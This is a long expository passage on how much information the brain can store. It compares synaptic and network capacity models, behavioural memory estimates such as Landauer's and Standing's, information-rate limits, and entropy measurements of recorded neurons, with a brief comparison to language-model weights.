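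How much a network can store also depends on its design. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin examine a later model of Hopfield's with 1,000 neurons and just under a million two-state synapses. Each memory describes a person by 50 properties with 20 possible values each, or 216 bits. The synapses have room for about 4,500 people, but in simulations recall noticeably worsened at about 250, or 0.05 bits per synapse. They compare this with a design that gives each person a separate neuron. With 500 such neurons, that design uses about the same number of synapses and stores twice as many people.

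### The best possible weights

The pseudo-inverse rule shows that the 0.14-bit limit comes from Hebb's rule and that other weights can store more. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out how much the best possible weights could store. The review *Neural networks* (2023) explains that the problem reduces to a single neuron, because each neuron has its own incoming weights and must produce its own part of every pattern.

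Such a neuron is called a perceptron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Gardner's task is to find weights that give the right answer for P random inputs, when each right answer is set to yes or no at random with equal probability. Every input rules out some of the possible weights, and at P = 2N typically none are left. Each answer carries 1 bit, so the limit is 2 bits per weight. The same limit of 2N random patterns applies to a whole Hopfield network, whatever its learning rule.

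These are favourable conditions for storage. The weights can take any value with unlimited precision, and the learning procedure can go through the inputs as often as needed. The answers need only be barely right, so the slightest noise could change them. The neuron stores only the answers, so something else has to supply each input in full. In a Hopfield network near the limit, a pattern may therefore be stable once the network is in it but unreachable from an incomplete cue. Retrieval then adds no information, because the cue must already contain the whole pattern.

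That may be why lower figures are common for networks that have to complete a pattern. *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* reports that it is widely believed, "though not proved", that these networks can store at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

The weight of a real synapse also cannot change sign, since an excitatory synapse can weaken to nothing but cannot become inhibitory. This halves Gardner's limit to 1 bit per weight. When inputs are equally likely to be +1 or −1, N weights can satisfy about 2N random conditions. Fixing the sign of every weight uses up N of those conditions, which leaves about N for the patterns.

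### When new memories overwrite old ones

All these calculations assume that learning stops before anyone tests the network, but a brain goes on learning. A Hopfield network that kept learning would pass its threshold and lose all its memories. Its weights would also grow without limit, which the strength of a real synapse cannot do.

Bounding the weights drastically reduces how much a network can store. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, recounts how Amit's group discovered this in the early 1990s when they tried to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing.

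Consider a synapse with two strengths, and let q be the probability that a new memory changes it when a change is called for. Once the synapse has become strong, nothing about it reveals whether it was weak or strong before. A memory starts out in a number of synapses proportional to q, and after t more memories the number that still carry it is proportional to

q(1 − q)ᵗ ≈ q e^(−qt)

A higher q makes new memories clearer at first but makes them fade sooner. Giving each synapse more possible strengths eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Fusi and Abbott showed in 2007 that a synapse with m strengths can extend memory by a factor of at most m², while the number of memories still grows only logarithmically with the number of synapses.

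With 26 strengths, a factor of m² would be 676. But the number of bits can't be inferred from the number of memories alone, because memories that last longer may also be fainter. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, combined the number of memories and their faintness in one measure. They modelled a neuron that receives a continual stream of random patterns. Afterwards it receives a mixture of old and new patterns, and the size of its response has to indicate which are old. A pattern counts for 1 bit if the response identifies it with certainty, and for less if it does not. They then searched for the learning rules that stored the most bits per synapse.

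When the neuron had few synapses, synapses with only two strengths stored up to 0.11 bits each. That is about as much as a synapse could store if its strength varied continuously and without limit, and about a fortieth of the 4.7 bits estimated from rat spines. Adding more strengths barely increased storage, because memories lasted longer but started out weaker to the same degree. Reaching even 0.11 bits required patterns with about half the inputs active and a rule that reset every synapse each time, so the neuron remembered only the latest pattern.

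Extra strengths did help when the neuron had many synapses. Beyond a critical number of synapses, total capacity grew only with the square root of their number, so each synapse stored less. In this range, capacity rose in proportion to the number of strengths before levelling off. The critical number depends on how many inputs are active at a time. If 1 in 200 is active, the critical number is close to 10,000, roughly the number of synapses on a neuron in the hippocampus. Barrett and van Rossum suggest that evolution may have kept neurons near this point, in which case more strengths would add little. Nobody knows the true fraction of active inputs well enough to confirm that, and the simulations went no higher than 8 strengths.

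The task also affects the result. The neuron stored two to four times as much when it had to learn a yes or no answer to each pattern, as in Gardner's problem. Barrett and van Rossum also cite 0.69 bits for the older Willshaw network, whose synapses start silent and can only switch on. That figure applies to a different task and measure, and to a network that stops learning before too many synapses have switched on.

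### Synapses with several time scales

A synapse can avoid part of the trade-off between vivid and lasting memories if it contains both fast and slow processes. In Fusi, Drew and Abbott's 2005 cascade model, a synapse has only two strengths, but it also has a series of hidden states. Each time a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, it moves to a state that is harder to weaken. Memories then fade in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than the exponential decay of a simple synapse.

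Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a model they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level of liquid in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid, weakening it removes liquid, and the change then spreads along the row. Each beaker is twice the size of the one before and each tube is half as wide, so every additional beaker makes the slowest process about four times slower. Liquid also flows back, so the slow beakers can restore the first one after a brief disturbance. In this model, memories fade as 1/√t, where t is the time since they were stored.

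The table below compares these models. N is the number of independent synapses. The last column leaves out constant factors, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

| Synapse | Strength of a new memory | Later memories it survives | For N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, changes easily | √N | log N | 9 |
| Two strengths, changes rarely | Does not grow with N | √N | 100 |
| Cascade model | √N | √N | 100 |
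| Benna and Fusi | √N | N / log N | 1,100 |

Benna and Fusi also proved that no synapse with a finite range can do much better than theirs, according to *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* is consistent with their work. In its model, capacity grew more slowly than network size when synapses had one time constant, and the paper suggests that with several time constants, capacity might grow almost in proportion to network size.

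For a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate that their model could extend capacity by a factor of almost 10⁷ over earlier models. This gain would require all 10¹⁴ synapses to be independent. They point out that in a fully connected network, different neurons receive almost the same inputs, so the number of independent synapses is only about the number of neurons. If the relevant number is instead the 10,000 or so synapses on one neuron, the gain is at most about 100.

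Other assumptions are also favourable. Benna and Fusi calculate what an observer could learn by inspecting every synapse. Retrieval followed the same scaling in two simple networks, but they leave open whether it would in a network as large and sparsely connected as a brain. Performance also drops sharply if synaptic strengthening and weakening are out of balance.

Some evidence supports the general idea. Real synapses become harder to weaken after repeated strengthening, and the model reproduces the finding that well-spaced repetition produces more stable memories. Neither result shows that synapses contain the particular chain of processes that the scaling law depends on. Benna and Fusi propose testing this directly by strengthening and weakening a synapse about 1,000 times in random order and tracking how long its strength stays correlated with its past.

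Hidden processes also complicate the physical bound. One of their simulations gave each synapse ten variables with 40 levels each, which allows 40¹⁰ configurations, or 53 bits. Only the first variable is the synapse's strength, so measuring strength would miss most of these bits. Adding variables would raise the bound indefinitely, but the number of memories stops growing once it reaches the order of N.

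Sparse activity can also raise the number of memories. If each memory activates very few neurons, memories interfere less, and the number a network can store grows almost as the square of its neuron count. Each memory then contains less information. This scaling also requires the fraction of active neurons to shrink as the network grows, which Benna and Fusi consider unrealistic for large circuits.

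### Storage beyond synaptic strength

Some researchers argue that all such figures are too low because they consider only the strengths of existing synapses. Neurons also form and lose synapses, so learning could store information in the choice of which neurons to connect. Specifying one partner out of 10,000 equally likely neighbours takes 13.3 bits. A more cautious calculation considers only the places where an axon passes close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. If a fifth of these sites are occupied and every arrangement is equally likely, the arrangement holds 0.72 bits per site, or 3.6 bits per synapse.

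Collins and Jin cite an estimate by Stepanyants, Chklovskii and colleagues that wiring and synaptic strength together can store 5 to 10 bits per synapse. They divide this by 10 to allow for redundancy, which leaves about 1 bit per synapse, or 10¹⁵ bits for a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses. The 5 to 10 bits are a physical bound, and nobody has measured the factor of 10 for redundancy.

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* calculates how much of this a network could retrieve. In a small example, a network learns its memories and then removes the synapses it doesn't need, leaving 28 of 49. It recalls exactly what it did before, so the bits per synapse rise by 75% only because there are fewer synapses. Multiplying the new figure by the original synapse count would therefore overstate the total.

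A sparsely connected network stores more in total if it keeps replacing unused synapses with new ones at random sites until synapses form at the sites required to store the memories. This takes many repetitions of the same memories, which the hippocampus might provide by replaying them.

Experiments have found that rewiring accompanies learning in adult brains. *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea, 2025) presents a model that stores memories by pruning and adjusting connections and reproduces experimental signs of rewiring. Together, these results make it plausible that brains store information in their wiring, but how many bits they can retrieve from it is still unknown.

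Dendrites could also add capacity if each branch processes its inputs separately. Barrett and van Rossum's model would then apply to a branch with several hundred synapses instead of a neuron with 10,000, and the neuron as a whole would avoid some of the losses that come with large numbers of synapses. Which branch a synapse is on could also store information, up to 3.3 bits per synapse if there are ten distinct branches. Both gains depend on whether branches store memories separately and whether the rest of the brain can use the difference between them, and neither calculation tests these assumptions.

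The psychologist Randy Gallistel has proposed that neurons store memories in molecules inside the cell. He argues largely from behaviour. For example, animals can remember durations and distances and calculate with them, which he thinks is hard to explain by changes in synaptic strength. The potential capacity is very large. RNA is a chain built from four kinds of unit, so each unit can hold 2 bits, and a strand of 1,000 units could hold 2,000 bits.

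But this is again a physical bound, and neuroscientists have not identified a mechanism that writes experiences into such a strand and reads them back into a neuron's firing. The information would also have to last. Fusi notes that none of the molecules known to take part in synaptic change survives a lifetime, so they would have to pass their information to their replacements. Francis Crick suggested in 1984 that a group of identical molecules could do this by acting as a switch, with each new molecule adopting the state of the majority. Such a switch could preserve a memory for years, but it holds only 1 bit.

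A more recent proposal involves astrocytes, non-neuronal cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. One astrocyte can contact more than a million synapses, and calcium moving between its branches could link synapses that are far apart. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, modelled N neurons joined by N² synapses, each wrapped by a branch of the same astrocyte. The model can store about N³ patterns, while a Hopfield network's capacity is proportional to N.

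The extra capacity comes from extra parameters. Every branch in the model has its own adjustable link to every other branch, which makes N⁴ links. N³ patterns of N bits each also come to N⁴ bits, so the model stores about 1 bit per link. With 1,000 neurons, it would need a million branches and 10¹² links. If each branch has only a fixed number of links, capacity falls back to about N patterns. Kozachkov and colleagues say experiments will have to determine whether such detailed communication inside an astrocyte is possible.

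Evidence so far indicates that astrocytes take part in memory. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, a review, cites experiments by Williamson and colleagues in which groups of astrocytes active during learning became active again during recall. Kozachkov and colleagues predict that blocking the movement of calcium inside astrocytes would impair recall. That result would be encouraging but ambiguous, because astrocytes also regulate synapses, so disturbing them could impair memories stored in the synapses.

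### Bits per synapse under different assumptions

The strength-based models allow anything from a few hundredths of a bit to 2 bits per synapse.

| Network and task | Bits per synapse | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network, perfect recall | 0.03 | 10,000 neurons, random patterns, learning stops |
| One neuron recognizing old patterns | Up to 0.11 | Learning continues, few synapses |
| Hopfield network, nearly perfect recall | 0.14 | Random patterns, learning stops |
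| Willshaw network, association | Up to 0.69 | Sparse patterns, learning stops in time |
| Perceptron, weights with fixed signs | 1 | Best possible weights, complete cues, no noise |
| Perceptron, unrestricted weights | 2 | Best possible weights, complete cues, no noise |

At these rates, 10¹⁴ synapses would store between 3 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. Choosing a rate for the brain would require knowing how sparse its patterns are, how complete its cues are and how many errors it can tolerate, and the answers probably differ between brain regions. The true rate could also lie outside the table's range. In Barrett and van Rossum's model, a neuron with 100 times the critical number of two-strength synapses stores about a tenth as much per synapse. Storing information in wiring could raise the rate above 2 bits per synapse if brains can retrieve enough of that information.

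## Memory tests: how much people are shown to remember

Psychologists can estimate how much a person remembers without knowing how neurons store it. They show people some material, test them later and work out how many bits would account for the scores. Demonstrated memory comes to around 10⁹ bits for a lifetime, about 1/3,000 of the lowest theoretical total for 10¹⁴ synapses.

Estimates of human memory capacity are older than information theory. In 1666 Robert Hooke multiplied an estimate of how fast he could think by the length of his life, and got the equivalent of 2 × 10⁹ bits for himself and 10⁸ for an average person.

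### Landauer's estimate

The psychologist Thomas Landauer published the best-known modern estimate in 1986. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments, his own and other people's, in which participants read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they answered questions, often true/false or multiple choice, which can pick up even a vague memory. Often a second group took the same test without studying the material, and Landauer subtracted their score to remove the answers an intelligent person could have guessed. He converted the remainder into bits and divided by study time.

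People remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Someone who is awake 16 hours a day for 80 years is awake for 1.7 × 10⁹ seconds, so this rate would add up to 3.4 × 10⁹ bits if nothing faded after the test. If people lost 3% of their store each year, they would end up with about 1.3 × 10⁹ bits, and if they lost 10% a year, they would end up with 0.4 × 10⁹. The rate of forgetting therefore doesn't change the order of magnitude much. Landauer's lifetime total was somewhat over 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes, and Merkle considers this estimate accurate to within a factor of ten.

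Landauer also worked backwards from what people know. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) summarize two of these calculations in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. In one, Landauer used how accurately people recognize pictures to estimate that they store 10 to 14 bits per picture. In the other, he used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sounds of each word. Vocabulary is a small part of the total, since even 100,000 words at 50 bits each come to only 5 million bits.

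Lawrence Hunter published a critical response, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer replied in the same issue of the journal with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), whose title states his main point. A person who has retained 10⁹ bits may have room for far more. Merkle went further than Landauer's estimate allows when he concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people already had in 1988. That would follow only if the machine wasted almost none of its storage, and the estimate left out working memory and physical skills.

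Landauer's estimate is about 10⁹ bits, but later writers have sometimes inflated it. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (Knight, 2025) gives it as 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits and dates Landauer's paper to 2001. One set of university course notes gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Knight cites Landauer as independent support for a synaptic total of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, but Landauer's actual estimate is almost 3 million times smaller than that total. The confusion may have started with an old upper bound of 10¹³ bits, which was based on a count of synapses in the cortex, not on memory tests.

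### What a familiar picture is worth in bits

Immediate memory seems to hold only about seven items. In *How Big Is Human-Memory, or On Being Just Useful Enough*, Dudai (1997) expects this limit to disappear once memories are in long-term storage, and experiments with pictures support this.

In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), Standing showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for 5 seconds each. The students then looked at 160 pairs, each with one old photograph and one new one, and chose the more familiar. They were wrong on 27 pairs on average, or 17%. Someone who has forgotten a picture still guesses right half the time, so there should be about as many lucky guesses as wrong answers. Standing concluded that the students remembered 66% of the photographs, or 6,600.

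Other groups, each shown 1,000 items, retained about 880 unusually striking pictures, 770 ordinary pictures or 615 words. As the sets grew, the proportion retained fell slowly while the number retained kept rising. Standing extrapolated that people shown a million striking pictures would remember 731,400, but his largest set of striking pictures had only 1,000. People also differ, and one participant, whom he reported separately, retained only 250 of 1,000 ordinary pictures.

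To convert such scores into bits, Landauer imagined that each picture leaves a random code in memory. In the simplest version, a picture looks familiar if its code matches a stored one. The viewer can go wrong only when a new picture happens to match, and then only half the time, because both pictures look familiar and the viewer has to guess. An error rate of 17% therefore means that 34% of new pictures looked familiar. If there are M possible codes and 10,000 pictures have each left one at random, then

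1 − e^(−10,000/M) = 0.34

which gives M ≈ 24,000, or 14.6 bits per picture. The whole set comes to 146,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per second of viewing, which is close to Landauer's rate.

The same scores could come from a much smaller memory. The test doesn't require viewers to remember the order of the pictures, so they don't need to store 10,000 separate codes. A checklist with one box for each of the 24,000 possible codes, ticked if any picture produced that code, would give the same answers. The checklist takes 24,000 bits, or 2.4 per picture, a sixth of what the random codes seemed to require.

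Timothy Brady and colleagues used a similar conversion in 2008. Their viewers saw pictures of 2,500 objects for 3 seconds each. When later shown one of these pictures beside a different kind of object, they picked the one they had seen 92% of the time. The calculation above gives about 14,300 codes, or 13.8 bits. This is the number of codes needed to explain one set of scores, and it does not limit how many pictures a person can remember, although Mollica and Piantadosi describe 2^13.8 as the number of unique items that human memory could encode. Brady's viewers also scored 87% to 88% when the two pictures showed different examples of the same kind of object, or one object in two states, so they had evidently kept details that a test with unrelated pictures would not reveal.

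Reproducing a picture would take far more information than recognizing it. Knight estimates that capturing what a viewer can consciously distinguish in an image takes about 25,000 bits. At that rate, redrawing Standing's 10,000 photographs from memory would take 250 million bits, about 1,700 times the total from random codes. People can't do this, but they can usually describe part of a picture they recognize. The amount of information they remember must lie between the two totals, but recognition scores alone can't show where.

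### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an English speaker has learned about the language by age 18. For each kind of knowledge, they calculated the learner's uncertainty before and after learning and measured the difference in bits.

| Kind of knowledge | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
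| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is about 1.5 megabytes, and 96% of it is the meanings of words. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions and allowed 1 bit per dimension for each of 40,000 words and idioms. Estimates of the number of dimensions run from 100 to 500, and estimates of the bits per dimension, based on distances between words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, run from 0.5 to 2. For the lower bound, they assumed instead that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and have to learn only which word goes with which concept. Choosing the right pairing takes log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits.

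The result for the forms of words depends on what the learner already knows. A word takes 43 bits on average if the learner can't use earlier sounds to predict the next, but only 16 if the learner can use the three preceding sounds. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is 10, well below Landauer's 30 to 50. To make these predictions, the learner also has to store which sounds tend to follow which, and the table has no entry for that knowledge.

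The estimate for grammar uses 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main structures of English. For each one, it counts the bits needed to pick the correct grouping of words from all possible groupings, which is 14 bits for a sentence of 11 words. Grammar also includes information that this count leaves out, such as whether a group of words is the subject or the object.

The frequency estimate comes from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that people sort words into levels of frequency and err whenever both words fall in the same level. This gives about four levels, which takes 2 bits per word. But people who guess on such pairs will be right half the time. Allowing for this gives about two levels and 1 bit per word, which halves the frequency entry and barely changes the total.

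The best guess averages 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person would learn 115,000 bits in a 16-hour day, so language would account for less than 2% of that. Mollica and Piantadosi left out several kinds of linguistic knowledge that are hard to count, including tone of voice, the accents of particular speakers and which words are likely to occur together. Some of this would overlap with what they did count, so it can't simply be added to the total.

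Skills are even harder to measure in bits. A person who practised finding targets among unfamiliar objects for about 70 sessions still had much of the gain in speed 22 years later. An experimenter can measure that gain in milliseconds, but expressing it in bits requires listing every possible outcome of the practice and giving each a probability. No such list exists for this skill or for riding a bicycle.

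### Ten bits per second

Measuring how fast people take in information also puts a limit on the estimate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, makes about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Gamers also press keys quickly, but they have fewer keys to choose from, and their rate is about the same (The New York Times, 2024).

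Results from memory contests are especially useful here because contestants must reproduce arbitrary material exactly, so we can calculate how much they remembered without assuming anything about codes. One record holder studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Another memorized the order of a deck of cards, which contains 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds and recalled it five minutes later, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant inspects a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one champion inspected it in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

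At 10 bits per second, 80 years of 16-hour days would bring in 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 2 gigabytes. At Landauer's 2 bits per second, people would retain about a fifth of this. The ceiling is only approximate, because Zheng and Meister's own table includes rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. At 50 bits per second, the lifetime total would be about 10 gigabytes.

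This is a ceiling only if people don't also store information that these tasks fail to measure, as they would with photographic memory. In a single published case, a person studied two patterns of 10,000 random dots on different days and mentally combined them into one three-dimensional image, which would require a rate of nearly 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found no later reports that support this case and point out that people with such memories would win every memory contest.

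People also feel they see a whole scene in rich detail. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion, because sharpness and colour drop off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze. As a test, they suggest asking dinner party guests to close their eyes and describe the room.

The measurements count only the possibilities that a task allows, and some critics object to this. A speedcuber can also see that the cube is not a bird, and would notice at once if a cat jumped on it. Being ready for such events may occupy a lot of neurons, but it adds very little to the information rate because rare events contribute little to an average. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each second that a cat will jump, watching for it adds about 0.00002 bits per second.

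A more serious difficulty is that the brain might unconsciously learn a great deal from millions of images that nobody could recall. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning that takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The argument works well for statistics that are the same all over the visual field. It hardly applies to faces, voices and places, which a person has to learn one by one, and nobody has measured how many bits those take.

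### How much comes in through the senses

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has popularized the opposing argument that people take in vastly more data through their senses than they could ever read. Zheng and Meister's own figures are consistent with this. They estimate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, and that the optic nerve carries up to 100 million bits per second to the brain. Over 80 years of waking life, one optic nerve could deliver 1.7 × 10¹⁷ bits, 10 million times the upper limit estimated from behaviour.

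The brain could not store all of that, since even the highest synaptic total, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, is 36 times too small. Much of the input is also repetitive, because a scene usually changes little from one moment to the next. A large input may still help with learning, because it can take many examples to discover a regularity that needs very few bits to store. For example, the kittens saw stripes for weeks and learned 2 bits about orientation. LeCun's argument therefore concerns how much data people learn from, which can be enormous even if they remember little of it.

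Knight assumes 200,000 bits for each moment of experience and 15 moments a second for 100 years, which comes to 9.5 × 10¹⁵ bits. Because a person's present experience depends on everything that came before, Knight argues that a brain working as a digital computer would have to store all of these bits, and that it can't be one because it lacks the room. This treats depending on the past as the same as keeping a record of it, but something can depend on its whole history without containing that record. A bank balance, for example, depends on every past deposit and withdrawal but takes only a few digits to store.

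### Why the synaptic figure is so much larger

At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is about 28,000 times the upper limit inferred from behaviour and 470,000 times Landauer's estimate.

Part of the difference may come from an error in the hardware figure. If cortical synapses have only two meaningful sizes, as the mouse data suggest, the total falls by a factor of six. Zheng and Meister add that most of the combinations of synaptic strengths included in the total would not produce a working brain. If the brain keeps facts in molecules rather than synapses, as *The physical basis of memory* argues, a synapse count is a poor measure of memory, but the gap could be wider.

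Losses in retrieval account for more of the gap. Networks in the theoretical models recover between 0.03 and 2 bits per synapse, which is 2 to 160 times less than 4.7 bits. Even at 0.03 bits per synapse, the total is about 180 times the upper limit estimated from behaviour.

Redundancy could explain much of the remaining gap. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in a picture, but a brain has to build a copy for each part of the visual field. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. Such copies add synapses without adding information. The brain may also spread each memory over many synapses to protect it from noise and the loss of individual connections. If redundancy alone explained the gap between 10¹⁴ synapses and 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, each bit would have to occupy about 6,000 synapses. That seems possible for circuits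 that repeat across the visual field, but nobody has measured how many synapses each bit occupies in memories of facts or events.

Knowledge that the tests miss is a weaker explanation on its own. To fill 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in a lifetime, a person would have to retain 280,000 new bits every waking second. The optic nerve could supply that many, but it is hard to see what information they would hold. If someone knows 5,000 faces and each takes as much as 10,000 bits, the total is 50 million bits, or 5% of Landauer's total. Perceptual and motor knowledge might well multiply his figure several times over, but multiplying it by 100,000 would take a vast amount of some kind of knowledge that nobody has yet described.

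The brain may also need spare room to learn quickly. It can't tell in advance which experiences will matter, and a Hopfield network that goes past its limit loses nearly everything it has stored. A brain that stays far below its limit can learn something new from a single exposure with less risk to what it already knows. Standing's students showed no sign of reaching a limit, which is consistent with this idea. But on the random-code calculation, 10,000 photographs required at most 146,000 bits, about 0.015% of a 10⁹-bit memory and far less of a 10¹⁴-bit one. The experiment therefore can't show how much spare room there is, and a test long enough to measure it might take more than a lifetime.

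## Counting possible brain states

Some comparisons use the number of states a brain could be in instead of the amount it stores. These numbers are enormous because each additional two-state unit doubles the number of possible states, so n units have 2ⁿ. A panel of 266 light switches stores only 266 bits but has about 10⁸⁰ possible settings, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe.

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is either firing or silent, the number of configurations is 2 to the power 8.6 × 10¹⁰, which has about 26 billion digits. Recording which configuration the brain is in takes one bit per neuron, or about 11 gigabytes. A one-terabyte disk has 8 × 10¹² bits, so its number of configurations has 2.4 trillion digits. Each count is 2 raised to the number of neurons or bits, so it provides no information beyond that number.

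### Weights and activations

A language model with 10¹² parameters at 8 bits each has as many possible weight settings as a one-terabyte disk has configurations. Its activations have a separate state space.

The 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B take up about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits each. The model's key-value cache holds 65,536 numbers for every token of text, or about a million bits at the same precision. At the maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the cache takes up 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, slightly more than the weights. An engineer choosing a chip has to count the memory for both, although only the weights hold what the model learned in training.

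The 11-gigabyte snapshot of a brain records only which neurons are firing. The synapses could hold over 5,000 times as much data, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each.

Most of the cache's possible configurations can never occur, because with the weights fixed, the text determines the cache. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each new token carries at most 17 bits of information. After any given text, the million bits that the next token adds to the cache can therefore take at most 2¹⁷ of their 2^1,000,000 configurations. Ordinary text produces even fewer, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish.

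A brain also visits very few of its possible states. One snapshot every 20 milliseconds for 80 years comes to 1.3 × 10¹¹ snapshots, or fewer than 2³⁷. Entropy is more informative than either count because it accounts for how likely each state is.

### Measuring the entropy of recorded neurons

Calculating entropy directly requires the probability of every pattern of activity. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, and an hour of recording in 20-millisecond bins provides 180,000 samples, which is plenty. A hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ patterns, far too many to sample.

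Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, got around this with a maximum-entropy model. The model assigns each pattern a probability

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

where xᵢ is 1 if neuron i fires during the bin and 0 if it doesn't. The value hᵢ controls how readily neuron i fires, Jᵢⱼ makes neurons i and j more or less likely to fire together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer adjusts h and J until the model matches the measured firing rates and the correlations between pairs. Many other distributions would also match, but this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes no structure beyond those measurements. Its entropy is therefore an upper limit on the true entropy.

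Schneidman and colleagues recorded 40 output neurons in a salamander retina as it responded to films of natural scenes. Correlations between pairs of neurons were weak, with 90% of the coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1, so the neurons looked almost independent. But one pattern across ten neurons occurred once a minute, whereas independent neurons would have produced it once in three years. Dependence between neurons lowers the entropy of their joint activity, and in groups of ten, the correlations between pairs accounted for about 90% of that reduction.

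In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013), Tkačik, Marre and colleagues extended the method to 120 neurons in a salamander retina. They also made the model match how often each number of neurons fired at once, because correlations between pairs alone could not explain how often the whole group was silent. The entropy was about 20 bits per snapshot, equivalent to about a million equally likely patterns out of 2¹²⁰ possible ones.

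Most of the drop from 120 bits to 20 comes from neurons being usually silent. Meshulam and Bialek (2024) report in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* that correlations between neurons reduced the entropy by about 25%, so independent neurons with the same firing rates would have had about 26 bits.

The retina produces some of the million patterns more often than others. For the full set of 160 recorded neurons, two randomly chosen moments had the same pattern 4.4% of the time, mostly because all the neurons were so often silent. The 120-neuron recordings contained about 127,000 distinct patterns, and 118,000 of them occurred only once.

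Larger recordings have too many pairs of neurons for researchers to measure every correlation reliably. In *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity*, Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed a recording from an earlier experiment of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. These neurons form 1.1 million pairs, but Lynn and colleagues used only the 1,484 correlations that together reduced the entropy most without forming any loops. In *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, Carcamo and Lynn (2024) allowed some loops and applied a similar method to 45 recordings of the mouse visual system. The totals for both studies in the table below follow from the entropy reductions they report.

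| Recording | Neurons | Time per snapshot | Entropy if independent | Upper limit with correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamander retina | 120 | 20 ms | 26 bits | 20 bits |
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 33 ms | 182 bits | 156 bits |
| Mouse visual system | About 10,000 | About 670 ms | 2,300 bits | 2,000 bits |

The true entropies of the mouse recordings could be much lower, since both models leave out nearly all the correlations.

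### Why the results cannot simply be scaled up

The retina's 20 bits, spread over 120 neurons, come to 0.17 bits per neuron. Multiplying that by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives about 14 billion bits, but there is little reason to trust this result, because the entropy per neuron was still falling as the group grew to 120 neurons. Tkačik and colleagues suggest that it may level off only at 200 to 300 neurons.

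Extrapolating from small groups of neurons can greatly overestimate how much correlations reduce the entropy of large ones. Schneidman and colleagues found that in groups of up to 15 neurons, the entropy lost to correlations grew with the square of the group's size, while the entropy of independent neurons grew only in proportion to it. They calculated that if this continued, the loss would cancel the entire entropy at about 200 neurons. They knew that the retina does not stay in one state, and took this as a sign that large groups must be strongly ordered. The same trend implies a 60% loss at 120 neurons, but researchers later found a loss of 25%.

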